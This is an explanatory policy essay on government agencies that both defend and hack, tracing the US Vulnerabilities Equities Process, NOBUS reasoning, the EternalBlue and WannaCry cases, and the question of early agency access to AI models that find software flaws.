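# Early access to AI vulnerability-finding tools for government agencies that also hack

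## Why the same agency fixes and exploits software flaws

Several governments have a single agency that both protects their own computer systems and breaks into those of other countries. The best known of these dual-mission agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Both jobs depend on finding flaws in software. An agency that finds one can tell the software's maker, who then repairs it for every user, or it can stay silent and use the flaw to enter a target's machines. Agencies faced this choice long before AI, but it has become more pressing because AI models now find such flaws in large numbers. Some developers let selected organisations use a new model before its general release, and dual-mission agencies have been among them.

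### One router, two outcomes

Suppose a company has sold millions of routers to homes, clinics and small offices. Owners manage the router through a login page, and the page's software reserves enough memory for a 64-character password. The programmer forgot to make it check the password's length. A much longer password spills into neighbouring memory, including the place where the router stores the address of its next instruction, so a carefully written password makes the router run the sender's commands.

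The missing length check is a vulnerability. CSE, Canada's signals intelligence agency, defines the term broadly as a flaw in how people design, build, run or manage a system that gives an unauthorised user access and so puts the system's information at risk. While the router's maker does not know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day vulnerability because the maker has had zero days to work on it, and no patch (a corrected version of the software) exists. The overlong password is an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses a flaw to break into a system or disrupt it.

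Suppose that an independent researcher finds the error and wants it fixed. She would usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, reporting the flaw privately to the maker and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the finder proposes a timetable, the two sides negotiate, and they publish jointly on the agreed day. They typically leave out the working attack code, to slow down anyone who wants to rebuild it. CERT/CC sometimes acts as go-between. According to TechTarget, most vendors recommend a deadline of 90 days, or seven days for critical flaws. The router's maker might reproduce the fault in the second week, spend a month adding the length check and testing it on every model, and ship the patch on day 60. The researcher might then publish two weeks later.

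The flaw is kept secret until a patch is ready because announcing it on the first day would show attackers where to look while owners could do little about it. CERT/CC warns that a public notice without a remedy can give attackers an advantage. Even after its release, the patch protects only the routers whose owners install it, and an attacker can infer the flaw by comparing the old software with the new and spotting the added check.

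CERT/CC reduces disclosure to two questions that a finder keeps asking, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" If the finder works at a dual-mission agency, some of her colleagues have other answers. They know that a foreign ministry uses the same router in its regional offices. The agency decides to retain the flaw, which means keeping it secret for use in operations. Its engineers start from her crude test, which crashed the router half the time, and build an exploit that works on every software version in use and leaves nothing in the logs. Operators send it to one office at night. The router then copies the office's traffic to the agency and gives the operators a way to reach the computers behind it. This can go on for years, while the maker keeps shipping routers with the same error.

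Exploiting the error may help the agency do important work. IPCO's *The Equities Process*, a page by the British oversight body for surveillance powers, gives the examples of preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people involved in child sexual exploitation. But everyone else who owns the router is left at risk, because a criminal gang or a rival service may find the same error and use it. An agency can lower that risk without telling the maker. CSE, for instance, can deploy its own protections on the systems of the Canadian government and of critical infrastructure, but these don't protect a household with the same router.

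Weighing these interests is an equities decision. In the United States agencies make it through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

### The case for combining the jobs, and the conflict

The most obvious reason to put both jobs in one organisation is that they use the same skills. Someone who has broken into routers knows which mistakes to look for when securing them. Probably the best evidence for this comes from the panel that President Barack Obama appointed in 2013 to review the NSA after Edward Snowden's leaks, because the panel wanted the jobs separated. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) reproduces a passage in which the panel accepted that experts learn from both breaking into systems and blocking break-ins. But the panel held that the two sides could and must keep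 collaborating even as separate organisations. So the disagreement is more about whether attackers and defenders need the same boss than about whether they should talk.

A second argument is that hacking can teach an agency about attackers. The NSA has argued that its missions "complement each other" and make it better at detecting and preventing cyber threats. An agency that has broken into a foreign hacking unit's servers can see which tools the unit is preparing, while a defender who watches only the home network learns of them when the attack arrives.

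Britain's decision to build its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) inside GCHQ shows how these arguments worked in practice. Hannigan (2019), who directed GCHQ at the time, describes the decision in *Organising a Government for Cyber*. Some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies thought they had a key role in cyber security, but very few of the people involved had deep technical skills. Within government, only GCHQ's information security arm and a small group attached to MI5, the domestic security service, recruited and kept experts. GCHQ also held the secret data and was already detecting the most sophisticated attacks by other states. Foreign intelligence allies could trust GCHQ with shared secrets and would have found a new civil service body hard to deal with. Ministers considered a looser arrangement that would put the various bodies in one place under a coordinator, but rejected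 it as falling short of their ambition.

Hannigan is an interested party, so his claim that industry "universally" favoured the choice deserves some caution. But he is frank about the drawbacks inside the agency. Staff often saw information security as secondary and unglamorous next to intelligence gathering, and many regarded a posting to the defensive arm as a step backwards or downwards. If the people who want to patch the router have less standing than the people who want to use it, a formally neutral weighing of interests may still favour those who want to use it.

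The conflict is that flaws the NSA's defenders discovered could help its spies penetrate targets if the agency kept the flaws secret, as Malcomson (2016) pointed out in *Which Cyber Side Are You On?* Adam Schiff, then a member of the House of Representatives, went further, saying he thought the line between collecting intelligence and securing one's own information was "virtually nonexistent" in cyber matters, according to ClearanceJobs.

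Doing both jobs can also make companies distrust the agency, however it decides any particular case. Defenders need companies to tell them about weaknesses and break-ins, but a company may hold back if it suspects that the agency's hackers will get the information. The 2013 panel found a lack of trust in the NSA's commitment to defence. It proposed turning the agency's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department, according to the copy of its report that Scoop published.

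The NSA did the reverse. In 2016 its director, Michael Rogers, began merging the defensive directorate with the much larger signals intelligence directorate, complaining in remarks quoted by Fortune (2016) of "two cylinders of excellence" with "walls of granite between them". Lawfare's *Trust and the NSA Reorganization* objected that the merger would hurt public trust even if insiders were right about how well the two sides would work together. The merger did not last, and Rogers's successor, Paul Nakasone, created a new Cybersecurity Directorate, which a former defence official described to Breaking Defense as "more a restoration of an older model than a transformational event". Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that unnamed current and former officials still consider the merger a failure. The NSA kept its defensive mission through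 all of these changes.

### Who holds which mission

The NSA, part of the US Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence and protects what US law calls national security systems. These include all classified networks and, according to the NSA, the president's nuclear command communications, but not home routers. Defense and offense overlap even within the cybersecurity mission. *Mission Is Just The Beginning*, an NSA recruitment page, lists "combined defense and offense operations" among the things the mission provides.

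US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, shares the NSA's campus at Fort Meade in Maryland, and one officer heads both organisations. Cyber Command defends the Defense Department's networks and supports military commanders with cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) recounts the official case for this "dual hat". According to General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts until April 2025, a 2022 study concluded that two separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive". The defence secretary and the director of national intelligence sponsored that study, so it was not independent, and the Congressional Research Service raises the option of an independent one. The same officer is therefore responsible for the security of classified networks and for the spies and military operators who might want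 the router's flaw.

In Britain, the NCSC is fully part of GCHQ. Its chief executive sits on GCHQ's board and reports to GCHQ's director, as Hannigan explains, although its headquarters is in an ordinary commercial building in London where most of the work is unclassified. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run offensive operations jointly, now through the National Cyber Force. GCHQ (2018) said that it does not disclose every vulnerability it finds. In a statement quoted by Bailiwick Express, it also said that it had reported flaws to the makers of every major mobile and desktop platform for over 20 years. Both statements can be true, but without figures we can't tell from them how often GCHQ keeps a flaw secret.

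The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) runs the country's main cyber security centre, collects foreign intelligence and conducts offensive operations in support of the military. ASD's *Responsible release principles* make disclosure the default, with an exception for the occasional weakness that offers "a novel opportunity to obtain foreign intelligence". Canada combines these roles by law. Justice Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) gives the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) a mandate that covers foreign intelligence, cybersecurity, defensive cyber operations, active cyber operations and technical help to other agencies.

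Other countries, and other parts of the US government, separate defence from hacking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the US Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators protect themselves. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is also defensive, and the Federal Intelligence Service handles foreign espionage. If CISA or the BSI receives a report about the router, its staff have no hacking operation that a patch would disrupt.

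These offices are not fully separate from agencies that hack, because they work alongside them. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) lists CISA among the partners with which Cyber Command shares insights for defending networks. The 2013 panel had considered going further by making the NSA's defensive directorate the core of Homeland Security's cyber capability. In the passage that emptywheel reproduces, the panel called this the arrangement for "an ideal world" but expected opposition in Congress to moving the directorate out of the defence budget.

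### Giving defenders a head start

An AI model that can find flaws in widely used software can help attackers as well as defenders. If its developer released it to everyone at once, attackers would have the easier task, because they need only one unpatched flaw to break in. A router maker has to check each report, write and test a patch, and wait for millions of owners to install it. Some developers therefore give a cyber-capable model first to selected defenders, such as the makers of operating systems and networking equipment. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* describes the aim as strengthening defences before attackers with AI can overwhelm critical software. The head start may be short. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Defense One that when such a model comes out, "other models aren't far behind".

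This kind of policy sorts users by who they are, which works badly for a dual-mission agency. The agency has a strong claim to be a defender because it guards some of the country's most sensitive networks and has the staff to use the model well. But a search of the router's code looks much the same whether the agency means to report the result or keep it, so the developer cannot easily approve one use and refuse the other. Adamski expected "a real equity conversation", since a flaw that the United States exploits in an adversary's network may also exist in its own infrastructure. The difficulty became a practical one in 2026, when the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model.

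Early access is only one of the ways in which a flaw found with AI can reach such an agency. There are four:

1. The agency runs a model itself. It chooses which software to examine, and unless it reports what it finds, the maker may never learn of the search.
2. An AI developer or a software vendor reports the flaw to the agency. If the vendor already knows, a patch is probably on its way and the agency has only a short period in which the flaw is useful for spying. If an AI developer found the flaw in another company's product and told the agency first, the flaw is still a zero-day.
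3. A government clearinghouse passes it on. Such an office collects reports from many finders, removes duplicates and sends them to the makers, and an agency with a seat there could see a large number of unpatched flaws at once.
4. The agency buys the flaw from a contractor or broker, or an ally hands it over. The agency may not know whether a person or a model found it.

Published rules do not always make clear which of these routes they cover. CSE's framework is fairly explicit. It applies to flaws from CSE's own research and to those "otherwise obtained", and assessors consider whether an ally supplied the flaw and has already put it through a similar process.

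## Secret flaws and the first US rules, 2008 to 2017

US agencies exploited software flaws for more than a decade before they had a common rule about which ones to report. Healey (2016), a Columbia University scholar who studied the subject with a class of graduate students, traces the practice back to at least the 1990s. He argues that the NSA's two jobs rarely clashed during the Cold War because the Soviet Union used its own communications equipment, so breaking into it did not endanger American companies. The internet changed this by putting the same products in American and foreign offices.

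In the early 2000s the NSA developed an internal procedure for weighing intelligence gains against losses. Dickie George, a former technical director of the agency's defensive arm, told Government Technology that staff who found a flaw in a product had to report it to a review board. The NSA's director had the final say, and no other department took part. Errata Security (2015), a security practitioner's blog, says that before 2008 a seller could sell the same zero-day to the NSA, the Army and other departments, which were competing to build the best arsenal. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests the government had a reason to coordinate that had little to do with protecting the public.

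### The 2010 policy

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a directive ordering several departments to write a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend US systems. *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (Schwartz and Knake, 2016) recounts that the plan recommended a Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Schwartz and Knake had both worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for coordinating security policy. A working group led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, then drafted the rules for the process in 2008 and 2009.

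The U.S. government's policy *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015) took effect in February 2010 but stayed secret until 2015. Agencies had to report any flaw that was "both newly discovered and not publicly known" to a secretariat in the NSA's defensive arm, which passed the report to the other participants by the end of the next working day. Their experts tried to agree on a recommendation. An Equities Review Board of senior officials then ratified it or, if its members could not agree, decided by majority vote. An agency that disagreed could appeal. Until the process was complete, participants generally could not tell outsiders about the flaw, although they could still warn organisations under attack.

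The policy covered flaws that agencies or their contractors discovered and flaws that companies or foreign allies reported to the government. It exempted flaws found before it took effect. Agencies could submit these voluntarily, but were expected to do so only where they saw an especially significant risk. In *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, Schneier (2015) complained that the NSA "plays fast and loose" when it decides which flaws enter the process.

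It is less clear what happened to a flaw after the board agreed to retain it. Healey writes that nobody had to revisit the decision. The released text does require the secretariat to record when each flaw "is up for review", but it gives no interval between reviews, and the government blacked out most of the instructions for retained flaws.

Agencies hardly used the process. A former NSC staff member told Healey that it was "dormant" in the years after 2010, while the NSA kept running its own. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, gave a milder account in an interview that Schwartz and Knake quote, saying that agencies had probably been disclosing flaws by default but had not kept one another properly informed. The policy was only an agreement among agencies, with no executive order behind it, so they faced few consequences for ignoring it.

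The panel that Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks did not mention the process in its report of December 2013. It recommended that NSC staff run an interagency review of zero-days and that the government generally get them patched quickly. The panel would let the government "briefly authorize" the use of one "in rare instances", for high-priority intelligence and after a review by senior officials. The White House adopted a new policy in January 2014 but kept it classified. The public first heard of it in March, when Admiral Michael Rogers told senators considering his nomination as NSA director that the default was to disclose flaws in products that the United States and its allies use.

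### Heartbleed and Daniel's questions

In April 2014 security researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. A computer could ask a server to repeat a short message while overstating the message's length. The server did not check the length, so it sent back the message and whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys. OpenSSL's programmers had made much the same mistake as the maker of the imaginary router.

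On 11 April Bloomberg reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The NSA denied this the same evening in a statement that Lawfare reproduced, and ODNI extended the denial to the whole federal government. A White House spokeswoman added that if any agency had found the flaw earlier, the government would have told OpenSSL's developers, according to *NSA denies exploiting Heartbleed vulnerability* (2014). The denials were categorical and on the record, and Healey treats the Bloomberg report as false.

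The denials also brought the process into the open. The White House said it was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need", as Associated Press' *NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities* (2014) reported. On 28 April Daniel (2014), in *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website, listed what he wanted to know when an agency proposed to withhold a flaw. His nine questions were, in substance:

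1. How widely do the internet's core, other critical infrastructure, the US economy and national security systems rely on the vulnerable product?
2. Does the flaw pose a significant risk if it stays unpatched?
3. How much harm could a hostile state or criminal group do with it?
4. Would the government be likely to notice if someone else exploited it?
5. How badly does the government need the intelligence?
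6. Could it get that intelligence another way?
7. Could it use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it?
8. How likely is someone else to find the flaw?
9. Is there a way to patch it or reduce the danger?

For the router, most of the answers favour disclosure. Clinics depend on it, a criminal could do real harm, the exploit leaves nothing in the logs and the repair is simple. But Daniel gave the questions no weights and said there were "no hard and fast rules", so a strong enough wish to read the foreign ministry's traffic could still outweigh the rest. Goldsmith (2014), in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities*, called Daniel's statement admirable but thought it implied a policy that fell short. The policy was looser than the panel's advice, which would have allowed brief use in rare cases for high-priority intelligence. The White House exception also covered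 law enforcement and set no time limit.

Daniel also changed who made the decisions. He now chaired the Equities Review Board himself, although the NSA kept the secretariat, and an agency that lost could appeal through senior committees up to the president. The Department of Homeland Security gained influence, and a former official told Reuters in 2015 that it was often the most vigorous advocate of disclosure. Yet a serving official told Reuters that the proportion of serious flaws disclosed had "not significantly changed" since the NSC took over. Either the NSA had already been disclosing most of what it found, or the reform had so far made little difference.

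The government published the rules only after a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the records in May 2014 and sued that July. The government first claimed that the whole policy was secret, then released a heavily redacted copy in September 2015. It had blacked out every reference to offensive use, including words already public in an older White House document. In January 2016 it withdrew most of these redactions, and the new copy confirmed that law enforcement agencies might use flaws too, EFF reported. That March, a federal judge let the remaining redactions stand, including those covering the names of some of the government units involved, according to Courthouse News.

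But the policy EFF had obtained dated from 2010, and two former White House officials told Reuters that it described the system before Daniel's reorganisation. The public still had to rely on a blog post and officials' remarks to learn about the process then in use.

The FBI soon found a way to avoid a review altogether. In March 2016 it paid a contractor to break into the iPhone of a man who had committed a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017) records that the bureau then declined to submit the flaw for review because it did not know enough about how the method worked. According to Healey, the FBI had bought only the use of a tool, and its contract barred it from learning more. Schwartz and Knake wanted an executive order requiring agencies to obtain the right to disclose any flaw they buy.

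### Nobody but us

Daniel's eighth question, about whether someone else will find the flaw, had a longer history at the NSA under the name NOBUS, or "nobody but us". Under NOBUS, a flaw that only the NSA can exploit doesn't expose users to other attackers, so the agency can keep it secret with little harm to security. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, told The Washington Post in 2013 that if exploiting a weakness in encryption still took "four acres of Cray computers in the basement", and he judged that nobody else could do it, the agency had no ethical or legal duty to get the flaw fixed.

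One supposed barrier is computing power. A flaw might make it possible to break a code, but only for an organisation with very powerful computers. Another is access. Much of the world's internet traffic crosses cables in the United States or allied countries, so the NSA and its partners can intercept data at points that most rivals cannot reach. A flaw that works only for someone between a user and a website is therefore more useful to them than to an ordinary criminal. The last barrier is skill. A flaw may be so obscure, or so hard to turn into a working exploit, that the NSA expects no one else to find or exploit it.

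The router flaw fails on the first two counts, because anyone who can reach the login page can send a long password. The agency could call it NOBUS only by assuming that nobody else would notice the missing check.

Critics doubted that such advantages last. Computing power gets cheaper, and a rival state controls the cables on its own territory. Skill probably spreads fastest. A leaked NSA memo from 2012 acknowledged that other states were improving, and Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the agency, told Healey that "we are not the smartest guys on the planet". A flaw that the NSA has bought is especially unlikely to stay exclusive, because the seller found it and might sell it again. Using a flaw can also reveal it. Denelle Dixon-Thayer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Reuters that the target of an attack can detect the technique and use it against others.

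Some former insiders thought critics exaggerated how often countries used the same flaws. Dave Aitel, formerly of the NSA, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, argued that there was no clear evidence that Russia and China used the same zero-days as US intelligence. If they were right, disclosing an American zero-day would deprive the NSA of a source of intelligence without taking a hacking tool from anyone else. Neither side had much data in 2016, though researchers have since tried to measure how often two parties find the same flaw. I think a NOBUS ("nobody but us") judgment is a forecast by an agency that also wants to use the flaw.

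### What the 91 per cent figure leaves out

In October 2015, the NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* put the share of flaws the agency had historically released at "more than 91 percent". It said the rest were flaws that vendors had fixed before the NSA notified them or that the agency had withheld for national security reasons. The NSA had therefore deliberately withheld less than 9 per cent of the flaws counted.

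The NSA's figure covers only flaws in products that had gone through its internal review and that are made or used in the United States. EFF pointed out that it omits flaws that never reached the review. According to Healey, a senior NSA official later said that the small share of flaws the agency kept secret also excluded trivial flaws and those in software that the vendor no longer updates.

A bigger gap is that the 91 per cent figure doesn't show when the NSA disclosed each flaw. Current and former officials told Reuters that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. If it had exploited the router flaw for three years before telling the maker, that flaw would still count towards the 91 per cent. The period the figure covers is also uncertain, since Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) reported that Rogers gave it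 for the previous year alone.

A percentage also doesn't show how many flaws the NSA kept or how dangerous they were. If the NSA reviewed 100 flaws, it kept at most nine, but if it reviewed 5,000, it could have kept 450. The flaws it keeps are likely to be among the most useful for breaking into systems, which tends to make them the most dangerous if anyone else gets them.

### Estimating the stockpile

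Healey's team made the most careful public estimate from such fragments. For the years before 2014, they started with a leaked budget line of $25.1 million for the NSA's covert purchases of flaws in 2013. They estimated how many flaws the money might buy, applied the 91 per cent disclosure rate, and assumed that other agencies bought about as many and that the NSA found about as many itself.

| Step | Simple version | Detailed version |
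|---|---|---|
| Flaws bought in US or allied commercial products | 250, at $100,000 each | 44, at $250,000 to $1 million each |
| Kept, if the NSA disclosed 91% | About 25 | About 5 |
| Kept, with other agencies' purchases and the NSA's own finds | About 75 | About 15 |
| Upper limit, allowing for a threefold error | About 225 | About 45 |

From this, Healey concluded with moderate confidence that the government had kept dozens of flaws a year. The second step is probably the weakest. The 91 per cent rate is an average over everything the NSA reviewed, but an agency that pays $1 million for a flaw presumably plans to use it. If the NSA had kept every flaw it bought, the simple version of the estimate would start from 250 retained flaws instead of 25.

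Healey estimated with high confidence that the government kept fewer than ten flaws a year after Daniel's changes. He relied mainly on press reports that in one year, probably 2015, it had kept about two of the roughly 100 flaws the White House reviewed. A former official who had worked on the process later cited the same figure, which Healey took as a sign that it was sound. Researchers caught only 40 to 54 zero-days in use worldwide in 2015, and Healey reasoned that they would have caught more if several governments were each keeping hundreds. This evidence is weaker because spies try to keep their use of zero-days from being detected.

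His team estimated the total stockpile from yearly additions, allowing for flaws that are used up in operations or found by vendors or other hackers. They concluded that it held dozens of flaws and found it hard to reach a total much above 50 or 60. The estimate leaves out foreign products that few Americans use, military equipment, and exploits for flaws that are already public.

A first test came in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unidentified, published NSA hacking tools. The cache held 15 exploits, several of them for previously unknown flaws in security products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, took this as proof that official assurances were false. Healey thought that the NSA should have disclosed the flaws but that a few zero-days were "hardly evidence of hoarding". He calculated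 that even if the cache was only 2 per cent of the total, the NSA would hold about 100 zero-days, though he accepted that a much larger leak might raise his estimate. The tools dated from 2013, before Daniel's board existed, so the leak was not evidence of how the board behaved, but it did show that a flaw retained under the old arrangements could stay secret for years under the new ones.

### EternalBlue

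The most damaging tool, EternalBlue, came out the following spring. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. An attacker could send specially built messages to run commands on another machine without a password and without its user clicking on anything. That made EternalBlue ideal for a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next.

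The NSA has never published a history of the tool. Former officials told The Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gathered a great deal of intelligence with it. They said officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft but kept it secret. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Equities Review Board ever considered the flaw.

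In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers offered a set of Windows tools for sale, including an exploit for the file-sharing service. According to the Post, the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. In February Microsoft postponed its monthly patches, which was unusual. That month a Homeland Security official told a security conference that the equities process was in regular use and that a stockpile was not in the national interest, as IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now* reported. Microsoft released the patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download.

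WannaCry, a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom, followed on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It used EternalBlue to spread. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted more than 200,000 victims in about 150 countries within days. In England, it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that the trusts cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The US government later blamed North Korea.

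On 27 June attackers released NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military. The attackers planted it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies and wiped their computers. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million. Tom Bossert, then the White House's homeland security adviser, later confirmed to Wired an estimate that the total damage exceeded $10 billion.

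The case against the NSA's decision is fairly strong. EternalBlue needed no supercomputer or special access to cables, so any claim that only the NSA could use it rested on the skill required. The thieves removed that barrier by publishing a finished tool. There is also evidence that the NSA had already lost its exclusivity. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had been using variants of related NSA tools since March 2016, months before the first leak. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, computer owners would have had five years to install the patch or replace their machines.

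But most of WannaCry's victims could have protected themselves. Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, two months before the attack, and the National Audit Office found that the affected health organisations had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The patch was at first free only for supported versions, and Microsoft extended it to Windows XP and other old systems after the outbreak began. Earlier disclosure would not have protected organisations that never installed updates. NotPetya is harder still to blame on one retained flaw, because it also stole passwords from memory and used them to enter computers that had the patch. The NSA's late warning did help, because without it the Shadow Brokers would have published a working exploit for a flaw in nearly every Windows computer before a patch existed.

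The CIA lost control of its tools in the same period. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of the agency's documents on breaking into phones, browsers, televisions and other devices. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the leak. Pindrop reported that critics faulted the CIA for keeping serious flaws to itself. Marshall Erwin, a former intelligence analyst then at Mozilla, said in The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma* that the debate had until then focused on whether someone else might discover a flaw independently. None of Daniel's nine questions directly addressed how likely the government was to lose its own exploit. In November 2017 the White House replaced the 2010 policy with a public charter.

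## The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process since 2017

On 15 November 2017, Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's main hacking unit, published the new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. It makes disclosure the default unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Michael Daniel had described a similar preference in 2014, but only in a blog post. Outsiders could now read the rules, including the list of members and most of the deadlines, while agencies were still using them.

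### What an agency must submit

The rules apply to every federal department and its contractors. They cover commercial and open-source software, products the government builds for itself, and industrial control systems. An agency must submit a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. The cut-off for "newly discovered" is still 16 February 2010, when the first policy took effect. A flaw counts as publicly known once the maker is aware of it or anyone has published information about it. Insecure settings, such as a router's unchanged factory password, are excluded from the process.

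The missing length check in the imaginary router qualifies. If an NSA analyst finds it, the agency must, as soon as practicable, submit a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or retain the flaw. The charter sets no number of days for this, and the agency itself judges whether the flaw meets the test. The charter's definition of a zero-day requires that it be exploitable, so an analyst who could only crash the router might argue that there was nothing to submit yet, and nobody outside the agency would know that the process had not started.

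Any agency that finds a flaw in NSA-certified equipment or NSA-approved cryptography reports it to the NSA, which then submits it to the equities process.

### From submission to decision

The NSA serves as the executive secretariat, which circulates submissions and keeps records. It has one working day to notify the other agencies, and those with an interest have five working days to say whether they agree with the recommendation. If the NSA wants to keep the router flaw secret and the Department of Homeland Security objects because clinics use the router, experts from both agencies meet the secretariat within seven working days. If they still disagree, they write up options for the Equities Review Board.

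The board meets monthly, or sooner in an emergency. Ten departments and agencies sit on it: the Office of Management and Budget, ODNI, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The FBI takes part through Justice and the Secret Service through Homeland Security. The Defense Department brings US Cyber Command, its Cyber Crime Center and both the defensive and the spying sides of the NSA. The health department has no permanent seat. The charter lets other agencies join a case that concerns them, but health officials could do so only if they knew about the router.

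Members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. Their preliminary decision becomes final unless an agency with an interest contests it. A contested case goes up through the National Security Council's committees and ultimately to the president.

If the government decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it normally tells the maker, because that agency presumably knows the flaw best. It can also ask another agency to do this, so the NSA could have CISA contact the router company. Whichever agency tells the maker must then follow up. If the maker refuses to act or moves too slowly, the government can take other steps to protect users.

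If the board decides to retain a flaw, it must review that decision every year until the government discloses the flaw, it becomes public or something else removes the danger. This closed a gap that Healey had found in the 2010 policy. The cybersecurity journalist Kim Zetter writes in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that if officials learn that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw, board members have one working day to decide whether to disclose it.

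| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Agency that found the flaw | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | NSA, as secretariat | 1 working day |
| Reply | Agencies with an interest | 5 working days |
| Expert discussion, if they disagree | Those agencies and the secretariat | 7 working days |
| Decision | Equities Review Board | Next monthly meeting, or sooner |
| Appeal | National Security Council committees, then the president | No number given |
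| Disclosure to the maker | Usually the agency that found the flaw | 7 working days, where possible |
| Review of a retained flaw | Equities Review Board | Every year |
| Reconsideration after someone else exploits it | Equities Review Board | 1 working day |

The numbered stages between submission and disclosure add up to 20 working days. Waiting for a board meeting can add as much as a month, so a disputed case could reach the router's maker about two months after submission if nobody appeals. Most of the potential delay is therefore before submission, while the agency decides whether it has anything to report, or during an appeal.

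### Weighing the router flaw

The charter sorts the considerations into four groups, and the defensive group is by far the longest. Members consider how widely people use the product, what access an attacker needs, how much damage an attack could do and whether defenders would notice it. They also consider how likely attackers are to discover the flaw or acquire knowledge of it. "Acquire" is broad enough to include theft from the government, which Daniel's nine questions left out.

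Like Daniel's questions, most of these points favour disclosing the router flaw. But members must also judge whether enough users will install a patch to offset the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers. This weighs against disclosure because many people never update their home routers.

Suppose two million of the routers are in use and owners of 40 per cent install the patch within a year. If attackers are certain to work out the flaw from the patch, disclosure leaves 1.2 million routers exposed to them. If the government keeps the flaw secret, all two million stay unpatched, but they are exposed only if someone else finds or steals the flaw. If the chance of that during the year is *p*, the expected number exposed is 2 million × *p*. On this narrow measure, disclosure is safer only when *p* is above 60 per cent.

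That calculation favors secrecy too much because it covers only one year. After disclosure, the maker ships new routers without the error and owners gradually replace the old ones, while under secrecy the maker keeps selling vulnerable routers. Automatic updates would also strengthen the case for disclosure, since a larger share of owners would get the patch. Still, the example shows how an official could argue for retention on defensive grounds alone.

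The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. Members consider how useful the flaw has been and might become, and whether it helps against high-priority targets or hostile hackers. They also consider whether exploiting it protects soldiers or civilians, whether another method would work, and whether disclosure would expose an intelligence source or technique. The NSA could argue that the foreign ministry's traffic is valuable and that its exploit works on every version of the router's software. Its case for keeping the flaw secret would be weaker if it could get the same traffic by sending a ministry employee a malicious attachment.

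Members consider one question about commerce and one about foreign relations. These ask what would happen to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out. The router company might stop sharing information with the NSA, and an ally might discover that the US government had left its clinics exposed. Both questions concern harm to the government, and members consider harm to the company's customers only under the defensive group of questions.

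The charter calls for repeatable and objective methods where possible, but it gives no weights. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that a reliable formula exists. She told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from many flaws in its own products. A company may know how many direct customers use a piece of code but not how many other firms have built it into medical devices or banking machines. The router's maker might not know that another company sells its hardware to hospitals under a different name, and the board would know even less.

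The board doesn't have to choose between telling the maker everything and telling nobody. It can:

- give selected organisations advice that reduces the danger without describing the flaw
- limit how agencies use the flaw
- tell US and allied government bodies about it in secret
- let the maker know by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain

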